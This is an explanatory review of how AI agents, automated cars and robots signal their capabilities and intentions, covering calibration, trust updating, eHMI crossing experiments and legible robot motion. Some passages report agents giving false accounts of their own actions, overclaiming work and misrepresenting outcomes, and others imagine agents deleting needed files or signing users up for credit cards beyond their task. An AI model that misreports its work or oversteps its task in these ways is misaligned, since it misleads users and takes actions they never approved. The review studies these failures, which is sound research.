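# How AI agents can tell users what to expect of them

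## What users expect of an AI agent, and how the agent can change it

An AI agent is a computer system that acts towards a goal with some independence from the person it serves. Examples include a language model that books flights or edits a program, and a self-driving car. People who use an agent, or who cross the road in front of a self-driving car, have to work out what it can do and what it will do next. They usually have little information, and they often get it wrong.

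Suppose someone asks the assistant on her phone to reorder "the coffee from last month" and puts the phone away, assuming the order will go through. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) reports tests of six agents that operate phone apps for users. They completed 50.0% of tasks on average, and 40.7% when the instruction left out part of the request, as hers does. Her order is therefore more likely to fail than to go through, but an assistant that accepts the job in fluent, confident sentences gives her no reason to suspect this.

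Her belief about the order is an expectation, meaning a belief about what an agent can do, how often it will succeed, or what it will do next. Expectations come from the user's mental model, or picture, of the agent. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey of research on agents whose behaviour people can interpret, includes the agent's beliefs, goals and capabilities in that model. Being wrong about any one of them is enough to make an observer predict the wrong plan. The phone's owner understands the agent's goal but misjudges its capability.

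A user's reliance on an agent is separate from her beliefs about it. Overreliance means depending on an agent where it fails, and underreliance means declining to use it where it would succeed. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behavior, whereas trust is a state of mind. A person may doubt an agent and still use it to save time. Counting how often people agree with an agent doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. People who accept everything from a highly accurate system will score well on that count, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, though they are merely complying. The better test is whether they accept the system's correct advice and reject its wrong advice.

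### Signals and cues

Users learn about an agent from explicit signals and implicit cues. An explicit signal is something the agent states or displays to inform the user, such as a written plan or a percentage beside an answer. An explicit signal about what the agent can do, or how well, is a capability statement. An automated vehicle's external display is the lights, icons or text that show other road users what it is doing. An implicit cue is a feature of the agent's behaviour or manner from which people draw conclusions, such as a car's braking, an assistant's fluency or a run of successes.

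Biologists also distinguish signals from cues. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) defines a signal as an act or structure that evolved because of its effect on other organisms, whose response also evolved. A cue draws a response too, but it did not evolve for that purpose. For example, a predator's height may frighten other animals even though it did not evolve to frighten them. The distinction applies fairly well to machines if design takes the place of evolution. A "yielding" light on a car is a signal because engineers put it there for pedestrians to read. Braking is a cue because pedestrians read it even though engineers fit brakes to stop the car.

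A distinction from the philosophy of language, drawn in Grice's *Meaning* (1957), helps explain how each of these can go wrong. Spots that mean measles have natural meaning, so we can't consistently say that they meant measles but the patient didn't have it. Three rings on a bus bell that mean the bus is full have non-natural meaning. Someone rings the bell so that others will believe the bus is full, and will believe it because they recognise that purpose. The conductor can be mistaken, so we can consistently say that the rings meant the bus was full when it was half empty.

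An explicit signal can be false because only a convention links it to what it signals, and the convention holds only as long as whoever controls the signal keeps to it. Someone can ring the bell that means a bus is full when it still has room, and an agent can print "95% confident" without succeeding 95% of the time. Smit describes an animal that signals an attack whatever it is about to do, and so wins every contest against rivals that always believe the signal. Such a system is unstable, because selection then favours receivers that respond differently. Users of a product that overstates its capabilities can similarly stop paying attention to its capability statements.

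A cue makes no claim, so it cannot be false in this sense, but people can draw the wrong inference from it. When a car brakes for a pothole, a pedestrian may take it as an offer to let her cross. Fluency misleads in much the same way. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, language models can present fabrications in the same confident prose as facts, so polish does not justify a user's conclusion that a model is reliable.

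The line between explicit and implicit communication is not sharp. Campos and Adorno (2024), in *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*, collected rival definitions. Some researchers call communication explicit when it is deliberate, others require it to be unambiguous as well, and Campos and Adorno call it explicit when the receiver can interpret it directly. Facial expressions are hard to classify because people change them when they know that somebody is watching. Cues can also become signals, as when baring the teeth, once a preparation for biting, became a threat.

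Grice gives the example of a man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect its owner. The man intends the detective to form a belief, but he is not telling the detective anything. A company that tunes a chatbot to sound assured because assured answers sell does something similar. The tone is still an implicit cue, even though the company chose it deliberately. Grice's remark about traffic lights seems the right model for whose purpose lies behind an explicit signal. A red light means that traffic must stop, and this involves somebody's intentions, even if it would be odd to name a person who means it each time the light changes.

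### Calibration and discrimination

When the signal is a probability, its usefulness depends on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated (or expected) probability matches the actual frequency of success. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it assigns 70%. Discrimination is how well the scores separate successes from failures, regardless of how high the scores are on average. The table shows three invented agents that each attempt ten tasks and succeed at five.

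| Agent | Stated chance of success | Tasks | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| B | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| B | 99% | 5 | 0 |
| C | 80% | 5 | 4 |
| C | 20% | 5 | 1 |

Agent A has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Its user learns that half the tasks will fail, but not which ones. Agent B, based on an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), gives scores that perfectly separate right from wrong, but anyone who takes its 99% at face value will be disappointed every time. Agent C has perfect calibration and decent discrimination, about what one would hope for from a good weather forecaster.

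*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes the usual measures of calibration and discrimination. Expected calibration error groups the forecasts by confidence level and averages the gap between stated confidence and actual success rate. It is 0 for A and C and 0.495 for B. For discrimination, researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. If ties count as half, A gets 0.5, the same as guessing, while C gets 0.8 and B gets 1.

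Poor calibration is often the easier fault to repair. Rescaling the scores afterwards can improve it, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes, and with a record of past outcomes one could mend agent B by relabelling its 99% as 0%. No rescaling would help agent A, which gives the same number for everything. (Overconfidence of the sort that coding agents show when they forecast their own success is a failure of calibration, whatever else may be wrong with the forecasts.)

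Comparing discrimination between agents takes care, because an agent that is better at the task also has more information to base its confidence on. Servajean and Servajean correct for this with a ratio that equals 1 when a model's confidence uses all the information available. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all scored below 1 on three simple text-classification tasks.

The same paper calls a score with zero discrimination "entirely uninformative". That seems too strong for a user who does not yet know the average. The phone's owner needed to know it, and she would have learned it from Agent A's flat 50%.

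### How a belief moves: an illustrative example

How much such a statement would help her depends on what she already believes and how much she trusts the statement. Suppose, for illustration, that she thinks the assistant succeeds 80% of the time, while the true rate is 50%. A Beta distribution can represent both her estimate and how firmly she holds it. Its two parameters work as counts of imagined past successes and failures, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also interprets them this way. Beta(8, 2) has a mean of 80% and describes someone who believes as if she had already seen eight successes and two failures. Ten imagined observations is a plausible total because *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which compares people's beliefs about an AI with this sort of updating, uses ten when people's own answers don't supply a usable figure.

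After $c$ observed successes and $f$ observed failures, the mean becomes

$$\frac{8 + c}{10 + c + f}$$

Now she watches the assistant complete three tasks in a row. At a true rate of 50%, this happens one time in eight, so it isn't very unusual. Her estimate rises to 11/13, or about 85%, which is further from the true rate even though she updated correctly on real evidence.

Suppose instead that the assistant had told her at the start that it succeeds at 50% of such tasks, and that she trusts this as much as 20 observations. That adds ten successes and ten failures to her original belief, which lowers its mean to 18/30, or 60%. She would typically have to see about twenty tasks, ten of them failures, to reach the same estimate from experience alone.

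However, she decides whether to give the statement a weight of 20. If she gives it no weight, it adds nothing to either count, even though it is true. Her estimate stays at 80%, and three lucky successes still raise it to 85%. Giving weight to a statement can also do harm if the statement is false. A false claim of 90%, also given a weight of 20, would raise her estimate to 26/30, or about 87%.

Real users depart from this arithmetic in ways that matter. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, modelled trust as a Beta distribution in which successes and failures can carry different weights. They tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with imperfect drones in a simulated surveillance task, and for most of them failures weighed more. If an agent succeeds at a rate $r$, trust in this model eventually settles at

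$$\frac{r w_s}{r w_s + (1-r) w_f}$$

where $w_s$ and $w_f$ are the weights of a success and a failure. With $r$ at 50%, and the weights of 20 and 50 that Guo and Yang use in one illustration, the result is 29%. Trust is not quite the same thing as an expected success rate, but a user who weighed evidence like this could watch an agent for years and still underrate it.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that people carry their beliefs about an AI from one task to the next. If an agent sets three alarms correctly, for example, its user may expect more of it when they ask it to order coffee.

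### What an agent has to convey, and when

A success rate is only part of what a user needs to know. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists five questions that an agent should help its user answer at different points in a task.

Before an agent acts, users need to know what it can do and what it is about to do. The first is harder to explain than it looks. When asked to chart a public dataset of leaf measurements, ChatGPT charted simulated data instead. It could browse the web, but the tool in which it ran code had no internet access. Telling the user that it could browse the web would have been true but unhelpful. To illustrate the second, Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that frees up disk space by deleting project files its owner still needs. Asking permission first would prevent this, but an agent that announces every trivial step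 will make the important announcement easy to miss.

While the agent works, the user needs to know what it is doing, early enough to stop it. For example, an agent told to book a holiday within a budget might email the user's boss to ask for a raise. Once the agent has finished, the user needs to know whether it changed anything else along the way, such as by signing them up for a credit card to get a cheaper flight, and whether it achieved the goal. Checking that it achieved the goal may take real effort, as with a hundred-page literature review that could contain invented references.

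Users run into most of these problems in practice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) identified 6,623 failures in Reddit posts about agents, excluding cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the task. One agent told its user that it could not email anyone, although it had a Gmail connector. In 11.5% of the failures, the agent departed from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved, and in 10.3% it gave a false account of its own actions. An agent overclaims when it reports work that its own record shows it did not do.

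These percentages are shares of complaints. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, they found no correlation between how often a failure appears on Reddit and how many of those users had encountered it. The failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) found a similar problem, though only with simulated users, who often mistook failed tasks for completed ones, partly because the agents misrepresented the outcome.

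In every case, from cars to companion chatbots, researchers can therefore ask whether the signal was true and whether it changed what people expected. To check whether it was true, they can compare a stated accuracy with results, or an announced plan with the actions that followed. A true statement can still fail to change expectations, as it did with the phone's owner. An explicit signal may also compete with a cue, as when a car's display says the car will yield but the car does not brake.

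Information about an agent can change what people believe about it without changing what they do. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI recommended "over 21" or "under 21", and some participants received information about its accuracy. The information raised their belief in its "over 21" recommendations by 5.8 percentage points, but made no meaningful difference to how they revised their judgements after receiving a recommendation. Similarly, when Campos and Adorno added cues such as gaze to an agent's explicit signals, people rated the agent as more transparent but took about as long to finish the task.

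## Automated cars that signal pedestrians

A pedestrian who wants to cross a road without traffic lights can look for a nod or a wave from the driver of an approaching car. An automated car may have nobody in the driving seat, or only a passenger who is reading. The pedestrian then has to use the car's motion, which is an implicit cue, and its external display, if it has one, to judge whether it will let her cross. She has a few seconds to decide, and unlike the owner of a phone assistant, she didn't choose this agent and has probably read nothing about it.

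The displays that automated cars use to signal pedestrians are called "external human-machine interfaces", or eHMIs. Researchers can control the display and the car's braking independently, so crossing experiments can compare an explicit signal (the display) with an implicit cue (the braking) more directly than most other research on agents can.

The lack of eye contact may matter less than it seems. Researchers believe that pedestrians at crossings without signals already rely mostly on cues such as deceleration (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021).

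### What pedestrians learn from braking

Braking is a limited cue because it takes time to see. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator study at the University of Leeds in which virtual cars approached at 48 km/h and began to brake either 43 or 33 metres from the pedestrian. At the decelerations used, the cars needed about 6 and 4.5 seconds to stop, respectively. One second after braking began, they were still doing about 40 and 38 km/h, which would be hard for a pedestrian to distinguish from a car holding its speed.

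The car that started to slow at 43 metres gave its cue about three quarters of a second sooner, but it braked more gently and stopped about three quarters of a second later. Even so, early braking seems to help. *Investigating Implicit and Explicit Communication of Highly Automated Vehicles in Japan* (Lau, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Soshiroda and colleagues in which pedestrians crossed faster when the vehicle began to slow early.

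A pedestrian can also mistake a slow car for a yielding one, as with the car that braked for a pothole. In *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) studied this ambiguity in virtual reality, using a car that slowed either for the traffic ahead or for the participant.

Two online experiments with the same design show how much braking alone affects pedestrians' willingness to cross. *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (2022) reports the first, with 149 people in Germany, and Lau and colleagues repeated it with 99 people in Japan. Participants watched videos, from a pedestrian's viewpoint, of an automated car or bus approaching at 30 km/h. The vehicle either kept going or slowed to 2 km/h, and the video froze when it was 11 metres away. A band of light under the windscreen was off, steady (the vehicle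 was driving itself) or pulsing (it would also yield). Participants learned these meanings beforehand, then rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 7. The table gives the mean ratings, with car and bus combined.

| Vehicle | Light | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps going | Off | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Keeps going | Steady | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Keeps going | Pulsing | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Brakes | Off | 3.9 | 3.4 |
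| Brakes | Steady | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Brakes | Pulsing | 5.7 | 4.9 |

With the light off, braking raised willingness by about 2 points in Germany and 1.3 in Japan. Both averages were still below 4, the middle of the scale, even though the vehicle was 11 metres away and had slowed to less than walking pace. People may decide differently at a kerb than they do when giving ratings at a computer, but many seem to want more information than braking alone provides.

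### What a display adds

On a braking vehicle, the pulsing light raised pedestrians' willingness to cross by 1.8 points in Germany and 1.5 in Japan. The steady light, which signaled only that the vehicle was driving itself, raised it much less, so most of the gain came from the message about yielding.

Participants in the Leeds study physically walked in a simulator, a room nine metres long and four wide with a street projected around them. They could step off the virtual pavement and cross a single lane. Sixty people each completed 50 trials. In three quarters of the trials in which the car yielded, a white band of light pulsed around its top edges and grille. For half of the participants, the light came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the others, a second after.

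Both groups stepped into the road sooner when the light came on than when it stayed off. Judging by the test statistics that Kaleefathullah and colleagues report, the average time gained was about 1.4 times the standard deviation of individual gains in the early-light group and 1.5 times in the late-light group. If individual gains roughly followed a bell curve, about nine in ten people crossed sooner with the light. Participants also rated the lit car as less risky and more trustworthy. As expected, the early-light group stepped out sooner than the late-light group. But the late light helped too, even though it only confirmed what participants could in principle already see. The car had been braking for a second when it came on.

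Part of this gain may come from the design of the experiment. The light never came on when the car was going to drive past, and when it stayed off, the car yielded in only a third of trials. The consent form had also warned participants that an unlit car might not stop. They therefore had a reason to hang back from an unlit car that they wouldn't have had if displays didn't exist, so the comparison combines the encouragement of a lit display with the discouragement of an unlit one. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* points out that researchers have paid very little attention to the effects of displays that don't activate. On a street where only some cars have displays, pedestrians would have trouble knowing what an unlit car meant.

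The experimental conditions also favoured the displays. Participants knew what the light meant. The Leeds team made it brighter after people in pilot tests overlooked it, and Lau and colleagues excluded 29 of their 128 participants for failing checks such as whether they had noticed the light and the changes in the vehicles' behaviour. Participants in Leeds were aged 18 to 35. Lee, Madigan and Wang (2026) observe in *Crossing in the dark* that much of the research has concentrated on younger pedestrians in daylight. The benefit on a real street could well be smaller, at least until people got used to the lights.

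Some evidence suggests that the benefits extend beyond pedestrians. In virtual reality, *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) found that automated cars' external displays also raised perceived safety and trust among cyclists and drivers of ordinary cars.

### When the display and the car disagree

The Leeds experiment also included two trials in which the display was wrong. In the first 36 trials, the light came on 18 times, and each time the car yielded. In trial 37, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car carried on at 48 km/h. It covered the distance in under three seconds, which is about how long it takes to walk across the lane.

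Kaleefathullah and colleagues analysed 53 of the 60 participants, leaving out seven who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't stopping. Of the 53, 19 (36%) were on the road when the car passed, and the car hit those who had gone more than about a metre. The same 53 people had each already faced an unlit, non-yielding car 12 times, and someone was on the road as it passed in only four of those 636 encounters.

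Almost everybody had walked to the edge of the road and paused. The 19 set off as soon as the light came on and realised too late that the car was not slowing. Kaleefathullah and colleagues infer that the other participants relied more on the car's motion. That is probably true of many of them, though some may just have been slower to start walking.

The researchers had expected the early light to be more dangerous because it trained people to cross before they could see the car braking. At the first failure, the timing of the light made no difference, with 10 of 28 people on the road in the early-light group and 9 of 25 in the late-light group. A second failure came after twelve more ordinary trials. Contrary to the prediction, nobody in the early-light group was on the road this time, but five people in the late-light group were. The researchers tentatively suggest that people who see the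 light early have time to check that the car is slowing and still cross early, whereas people who see it late don't have time to check. This difference rests on five people, so the finding needs to be replicated.

Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) reported a seemingly opposite result in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*. They put 18 people in a virtual-reality street, where a waste container blocking the pavement and a banknote lying in the road gave them reasons to cross. Each person encountered a car 12 times. A green walking figure on the car's grille meant that it would stop, and a yellow hand meant that it would not. Nine participants saw the wrong symbol in the ninth encounter, and all nine waited.

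Some of the nine saw the green figure on a car that kept going, and relied on the car's motion. The others saw the yellow hand on a car that stopped, and told the experimenter that they had waited because of the hand. A single cautious rule of crossing only if the display and the car's motion agree would produce both results.

The sample is too small to establish that people generally follow that rule. The two errors alternated between participants, so only four or five people saw the green figure on a car that did not stop. Even if 36% of people would step out in that situation, as in Leeds, there would be an 11% to 17% chance that none of those four or five did.

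Video experiments provide more evidence. *Highly automated vehicles' communicated intents to interact with pedestrians and pedestrians' appraisals* (Oehl, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2026) added Dutch and British samples to earlier ones from Germany, Japan and Singapore. In all five countries, a light signalling that the car would yield made people feel safer and more willing to cross. When the light and the car's motion conflicted, participants tended to rely on the light, though the degree varied slightly by country. The study appeared as a conference abstract without sample sizes or ratings, so the German and Japanese figures are the best guide to how much participants relied on the light.

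In those figures, a pulsing light on a vehicle that kept going produced a willingness to cross of 3.5 in Germany and 3.4 in Japan. The Japanese rating is almost identical to the one for a braking vehicle with its light off (3.37 against 3.38). Ratings below the middle of the scale don't suggest that people simply obeyed the light. They suggest that the light carried about as much weight as the braking. This is worrying enough, because when the video froze the vehicle was 1.3 seconds away. (Lau and colleagues also report that people felt safer with the pulsing light on a vehicle that kept going than on one that braked, but those two figures fit the paper's own averages only if they are swapped.)

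In Germany, the light raised willingness to cross by 1.8 points whether or not the vehicle braked. If people had used braking to check the light, the light should have had little effect when the vehicle wasn't braking. They seem to have treated the light and the braking as separate reasons to cross and added them together.

People disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. When the light pulsed and the vehicle kept going, the German ratings had a standard deviation of about 2, compared with about 1.2 when the light was off. For the car, willingness to cross correlated at 0.81 with how helpful people found the light, but at only 0.24 with how helpful they found the vehicle's motion. So some people probably followed the light and others disregarded it, much as they did in Leeds.

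Lau and colleagues suggest that Japanese participants trusted the light because people in Japan follow traffic rules closely. That may be part of the reason, but German participants gave equally high ratings for the same conflict, and both groups had watched tutorials on what the light meant.

### "I am braking" and "I intend to yield to you"

All these failures involved a false signal, but a true signal can also mislead people, depending on what it is about. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* compares a message about the car's state, "I am braking", with one about its intention towards a particular person, "I intend to yield to you". Participants watched videos of an approaching car and indicated when they would start to cross.

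"I am braking" is the easier message to keep true, since engineers can wire a light directly to the brakes. However, cars brake for many reasons, and a person waiting at the kerb will naturally assume that a message facing her is meant for her. Even though the message is true, she can wrongly conclude that the car is stopping for her, as she might have from the braking itself. Kaleefathullah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a brake light on the front of a car made people more inclined to cross when it came on before the car began to slow, apparently because they took it as an invitation. The word "WALK" had the same effect.

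The message "I intend to yield to you" closes that gap for the person it is meant for, but others have to work out who "you" is. The Leeds team says their failure trial could happen this way in real traffic, when a car signals that it will stop for someone further down the road and someone nearer steps out. A pulsing light doesn't even include the word "you". According to Holländer and colleagues, some people read external signals as instructions to cross, while others read them as statements of what the vehicle will do.

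This confusion can also arise with only one pedestrian. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), 45 people wearing headsets that tracked their gaze crossed a virtual road with two lanes in each direction. The cars displayed advice ("Walk" or "Stop"), a description of what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), or nothing. People were misled mainly when a car yielded in one lane and they applied its message, which was correct for that lane, to another.

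In these situations the advice caused more misjudgements than the descriptions did. A plausible reason is that "Walk" implies the whole road is safe to cross, although the car can only indicate what it will do itself, whereas "Braking" is obviously about one car. The descriptions also had drawbacks. People looked at them for longer, spread their gaze over more of the vehicles in other lanes, and had a higher cognitive load. Of the 45 participants, 35 were researchers or practitioners in transport, and members of the public might well be easier to mislead.

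### Whether cars need displays

Some argue that automated cars need displays because pedestrians no longer get signals from a driver and because braking is slow and ambiguous. Others argue that the car's motion is enough and that a display adds a new way to fail. Madigan, Lee and colleagues give the second view some support in *Pedestrian interactions with Automated Vehicles*. Their 38 participants' most important source of information was whether the car behaved as if it was yielding. Displays may also make people less attentive to traffic. In a Japanese experiment that Lau and colleagues describe, pedestrians scanned the traffic less and crossed more carelessly when the car displayed the messages "After you" and "I will stop" than when the display was off.

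The Leeds failures count against the second position's claim that pedestrians decide by motion alone. If they did, a false light would have been harmless, and 19 people would not have been on the road. The failures support its other claim, that a faulty display is dangerous, because they show that displays influence people. The evidence that displays help is also reasonably good. When the vehicle really was stopping, the pulsing light moved people from undecided to fairly willing to cross, and it got them across the road sooner.

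A light that comes on only once the car is braking seems the best compromise. It still saved time in Leeds, and if engineers wire it so that it cannot come on otherwise, the failure that put 19 people on the road cannot happen. However, it gives less of a head start than an early light. It also signals only that the car is braking, so it would still mislead people when the car was stopping for somebody else.

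A single fright may not teach pedestrians to check the car for themselves, because their trust recovers quickly. In the Leeds failure trials, average trust fell to about 2 on a 10-point scale, then recovered most of the way as soon as the display worked again. The early-light group still reported less trust than before, and both groups stepped out later. Among Holländer and colleagues' participants, trust recovered on the next encounter. Afterwards, only two of the nine who had seen a wrong symbol said the car had not behaved as they expected.

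Holländer and colleagues take the quick recovery as a sign of possible overtrust, but the recovery alone is close to what Bayesian updating would produce. Suppose a participant in Leeds started as if she had already seen one correct signal and one incorrect one. Including a practice trial, she then saw 19 correct signals, which puts the chance that the next will be correct at 20/21, or 95%. One failure lowers this to 20/22, or 91%, and the six correct signals in the next block raise it to 26/28, or 93%. Her mistake was to step out while there was still a 5% chance that the signal was wrong, when she could have found out by watching the car for another second.

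Real displays would have to be far more reliable than that, so people would have even fewer chances to learn from failures. Suppose a display comes on wrongly once in 10,000 encounters. A person who meets ten such cars a day would see a false signal about once every three years, after thousands of correct ones. If she stepped out 36% of the time, she would walk in front of a moving car every seven or eight years. The true proportion might be higher, because the participants in Leeds had seen the light work fewer than 20 times before it failed.

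## Robots that act as expected or explain themselves

A braking car informs pedestrians only as a side effect of stopping. Engineers can also plan a robot's movements partly to inform the people watching, which puts those movements somewhere between a cue and a signal. For example, a robot arm might swing wide of one of two cups to show that it is reaching for the other. When movement is not enough, the robot can explain its plan, or choose a plan that people already expect and so don't need explained.

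### Motion that shows where a robot is going

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two properties of movement that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently work out the goal from the movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this with handwriting. We write a diary in our usual scrawl, as our friends would expect, but write more carefully when other people have to read it.

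Suppose two cups stand close together and a robot reaches for the one on the right. The predictable movement is a straight line, but at first the robot could be reaching for either cup. A path that curves out to the right is less expected but makes the goal clear sooner.

To calculate how much clearer, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect efficient movement. Let $C$ be the cost of a path, such as its length, and let $V_G(X)$ be the cost of the cheapest path from $X$ to a goal $G$. Once the hand has moved along a path $\xi$ from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, the observer's probability for $G$ is

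$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

where $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponents measure a detour: the cost so far, plus the cheapest way to finish, minus the cheapest way to have done the whole thing. The bigger the detour for a given goal, the less probable that goal becomes.

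As an invented example, suppose both cups are 10 units from the hand and 4 units apart, and seem equally likely at first. After moving 4 units straight towards the right-hand cup, the hand is 6 units from it and about 6.5 from the other. The detours are 0 and 0.5, which gives the right-hand cup a probability of about 62%. If the hand swings out instead, it might be 6.3 units from the right-hand cup and 7.7 from the other after travelling 4.3 units. The detours are now 0.6 and 2.0, so the probability rises to about 80%, although the reach is only 6% longer.

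The legibility score averages this probability for the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part. A planner starts with the most predictable path and adjusts it to raise the score. The resulting movements are exaggerated, like those animators draw, though nobody programmed the planner to exaggerate.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested this online with 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, legible motion averaged 6.75 and predictable motion 5.73, against 2.5 for random guessing. Other participants rated how well each movement matched their expectations. The predictable path scored higher for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. The researchers then asked five more people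 how they expected HERB to move, and each imagined a different movement for a different reason. One thought it would move one joint at a time, and another thought it would grasp the bottle from above.

Exaggeration can also go too far. Without a limit, the planner can make a path less and less like the expected one, so Dragan and Srinivasa capped how far the path could depart from it and tested different caps. Legibility improved up to a cap of 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were more confident of the right goal when the cap was 40 than when it was 320, and more of them thought the robot was heading for neither object when the cap was 320. The formula doesn't allow for a goal outside the list, because it divides all the probability among the listed goals.

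*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that if a robot jitters or suddenly changes its route, its movement can be unpredictable even when the goal is obvious.

Legible motion can change what people do as well as what they believe. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people shared control of a robot that inferred which goal they were steering towards. When the robot's movements showed which goal it had inferred, people could hand over control sooner and their effort fell by 27%, but the task took 12% longer (about 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9).

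### Motion that shows what a robot cannot do

A robot that reaches for a cup, fails to lift it and stops may leave people unsure what it was trying to do or what went wrong. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed movements that convey both. In their main example, a robot grips a cup that is too heavy to lift and raises its elbow while its hand stays in place, as a person might when straining to lift a suitcase.

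The robot first performs the task normally until its hand reaches the failure point $x_f$, where it grips the cup. Had the lift worked, the hand would have ended up at $x_d$. The robot then computes an "attempt", a sequence of joint positions $\xi_0, \dots, \xi_T$ that solves

$$\xi^* = \arg\min_{\xi}\; c(\xi; x_f, x_d) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert \xi_{t+1}-\xi_t\rVert^2$$

while the hand stays at $x_f$ and the robot avoids collisions. The second term penalises jerky movement, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The first term measures how little the attempt resembles success.

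The hard part was defining that resemblance. If the robot copied the change in its joint angles during a successful lift, its elbow went down. If each part of its arm copied its own movement during a successful push, the robot swung to the left. What worked was to have the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the movement that the hand could not make. For each of these parts, Kwon and colleagues compared its movement $v_1$ with the hand's missing movement $v_2 = x_d - x_f$, using the cost

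$$-\lVert v_1\rVert\,\lVert v_2\rVert\,(\cos\theta)^k$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Larger movements lower the cost, which makes the attempt easier to notice, and a larger $k$ makes the right direction matter more. The robot then rewinds and repeats the attempt twice. In two preliminary studies of 60 people each, participants preferred fast attempts with slower rewinds, and three attempts to one.

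In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup, opening a locked cabinet or pushing an immovable shelf. Half saw the optimised attempts, and the rest saw an existing method in which the robot repeatedly moves to the failure point and back. With the optimised attempts, 95% ranked the correct goal first out of four, compared with 60% for the repeated failures. The gains were largest for pushing, because a hand resting against a shelf gives little indication of the robot's goal, whereas a hand around a cup already suggests lifting.

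People found the cause harder to identify. The correct cause's average rank improved from 3.02 to 1.98 out of five. Another option, that the robot was not strong enough, was also a fair reading, and the method isn't designed to distinguish a heavy cup from a weak robot. That difference matters to someone deciding what else to ask the robot to do, because a weak robot will fail with other cups too. Kwon and colleagues hoped these movements would help people judge a robot's abilities on other tasks, but the study only measured whether people understood the failure they saw.

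Participants also rated the robot with optimised attempts as more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it again, although both robots had failed at the same tasks. The method covers only cases in which the hand can't move an object any further, so it doesn't apply to a robot that can't see the cup or grip it.

A robot may also be physically able to do a task but unsure what it is looking at. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) designed four arm movements to show different degrees of uncertainty. The "confident" arm goes straight to the object, the "curious" one looks from side to side as it approaches, the "hesitant" one keeps backing off, and the "fearful" one retreats abruptly and shivers. The intended label was the most common answer for every movement. Of the 55 viewers, 47 chose it for the confident arm but only 29 for the curious one. Thirteen people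 called the curious arm hesitant, and 14 called the hesitant arm fearful. The study shows that people can often read these movements, but the researchers set them by hand, and a useful robot would also have to hesitate only when it was unsure.

### Adding a signal to motion

*Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) compared motion alone with motion plus an explicit signal. Twelve people walked across a room while a small wheeled robot crossed their path at right angles. The robot was set to give priority to the person in half of the trials and to itself in the other half. Participants had to work out who had priority and pass in front of the robot or behind it.

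In the baseline condition, the robot only avoided collisions. In the motion-only condition, it predicted how the person would respond to its movements and planned accordingly. In the third condition, it could also make a device on the person's body vibrate. One long vibration meant the robot would go first, and three short ones meant the person should. Each condition had 20 trials. The first ten were practice, and the experimenters revealed the robot's intention after each of those.

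| Measure | Baseline | Motion only | Motion and vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed in front, person had priority | 33% | 72% | 94% |
| Passed in front, robot had priority | 55% | 50% | 11% |
| Path length, person had priority | 6.79 m | 6.62 m | 6.42 m |
| Path length, robot had priority | 6.91 m | 6.68 m | 6.64 m |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.6 |

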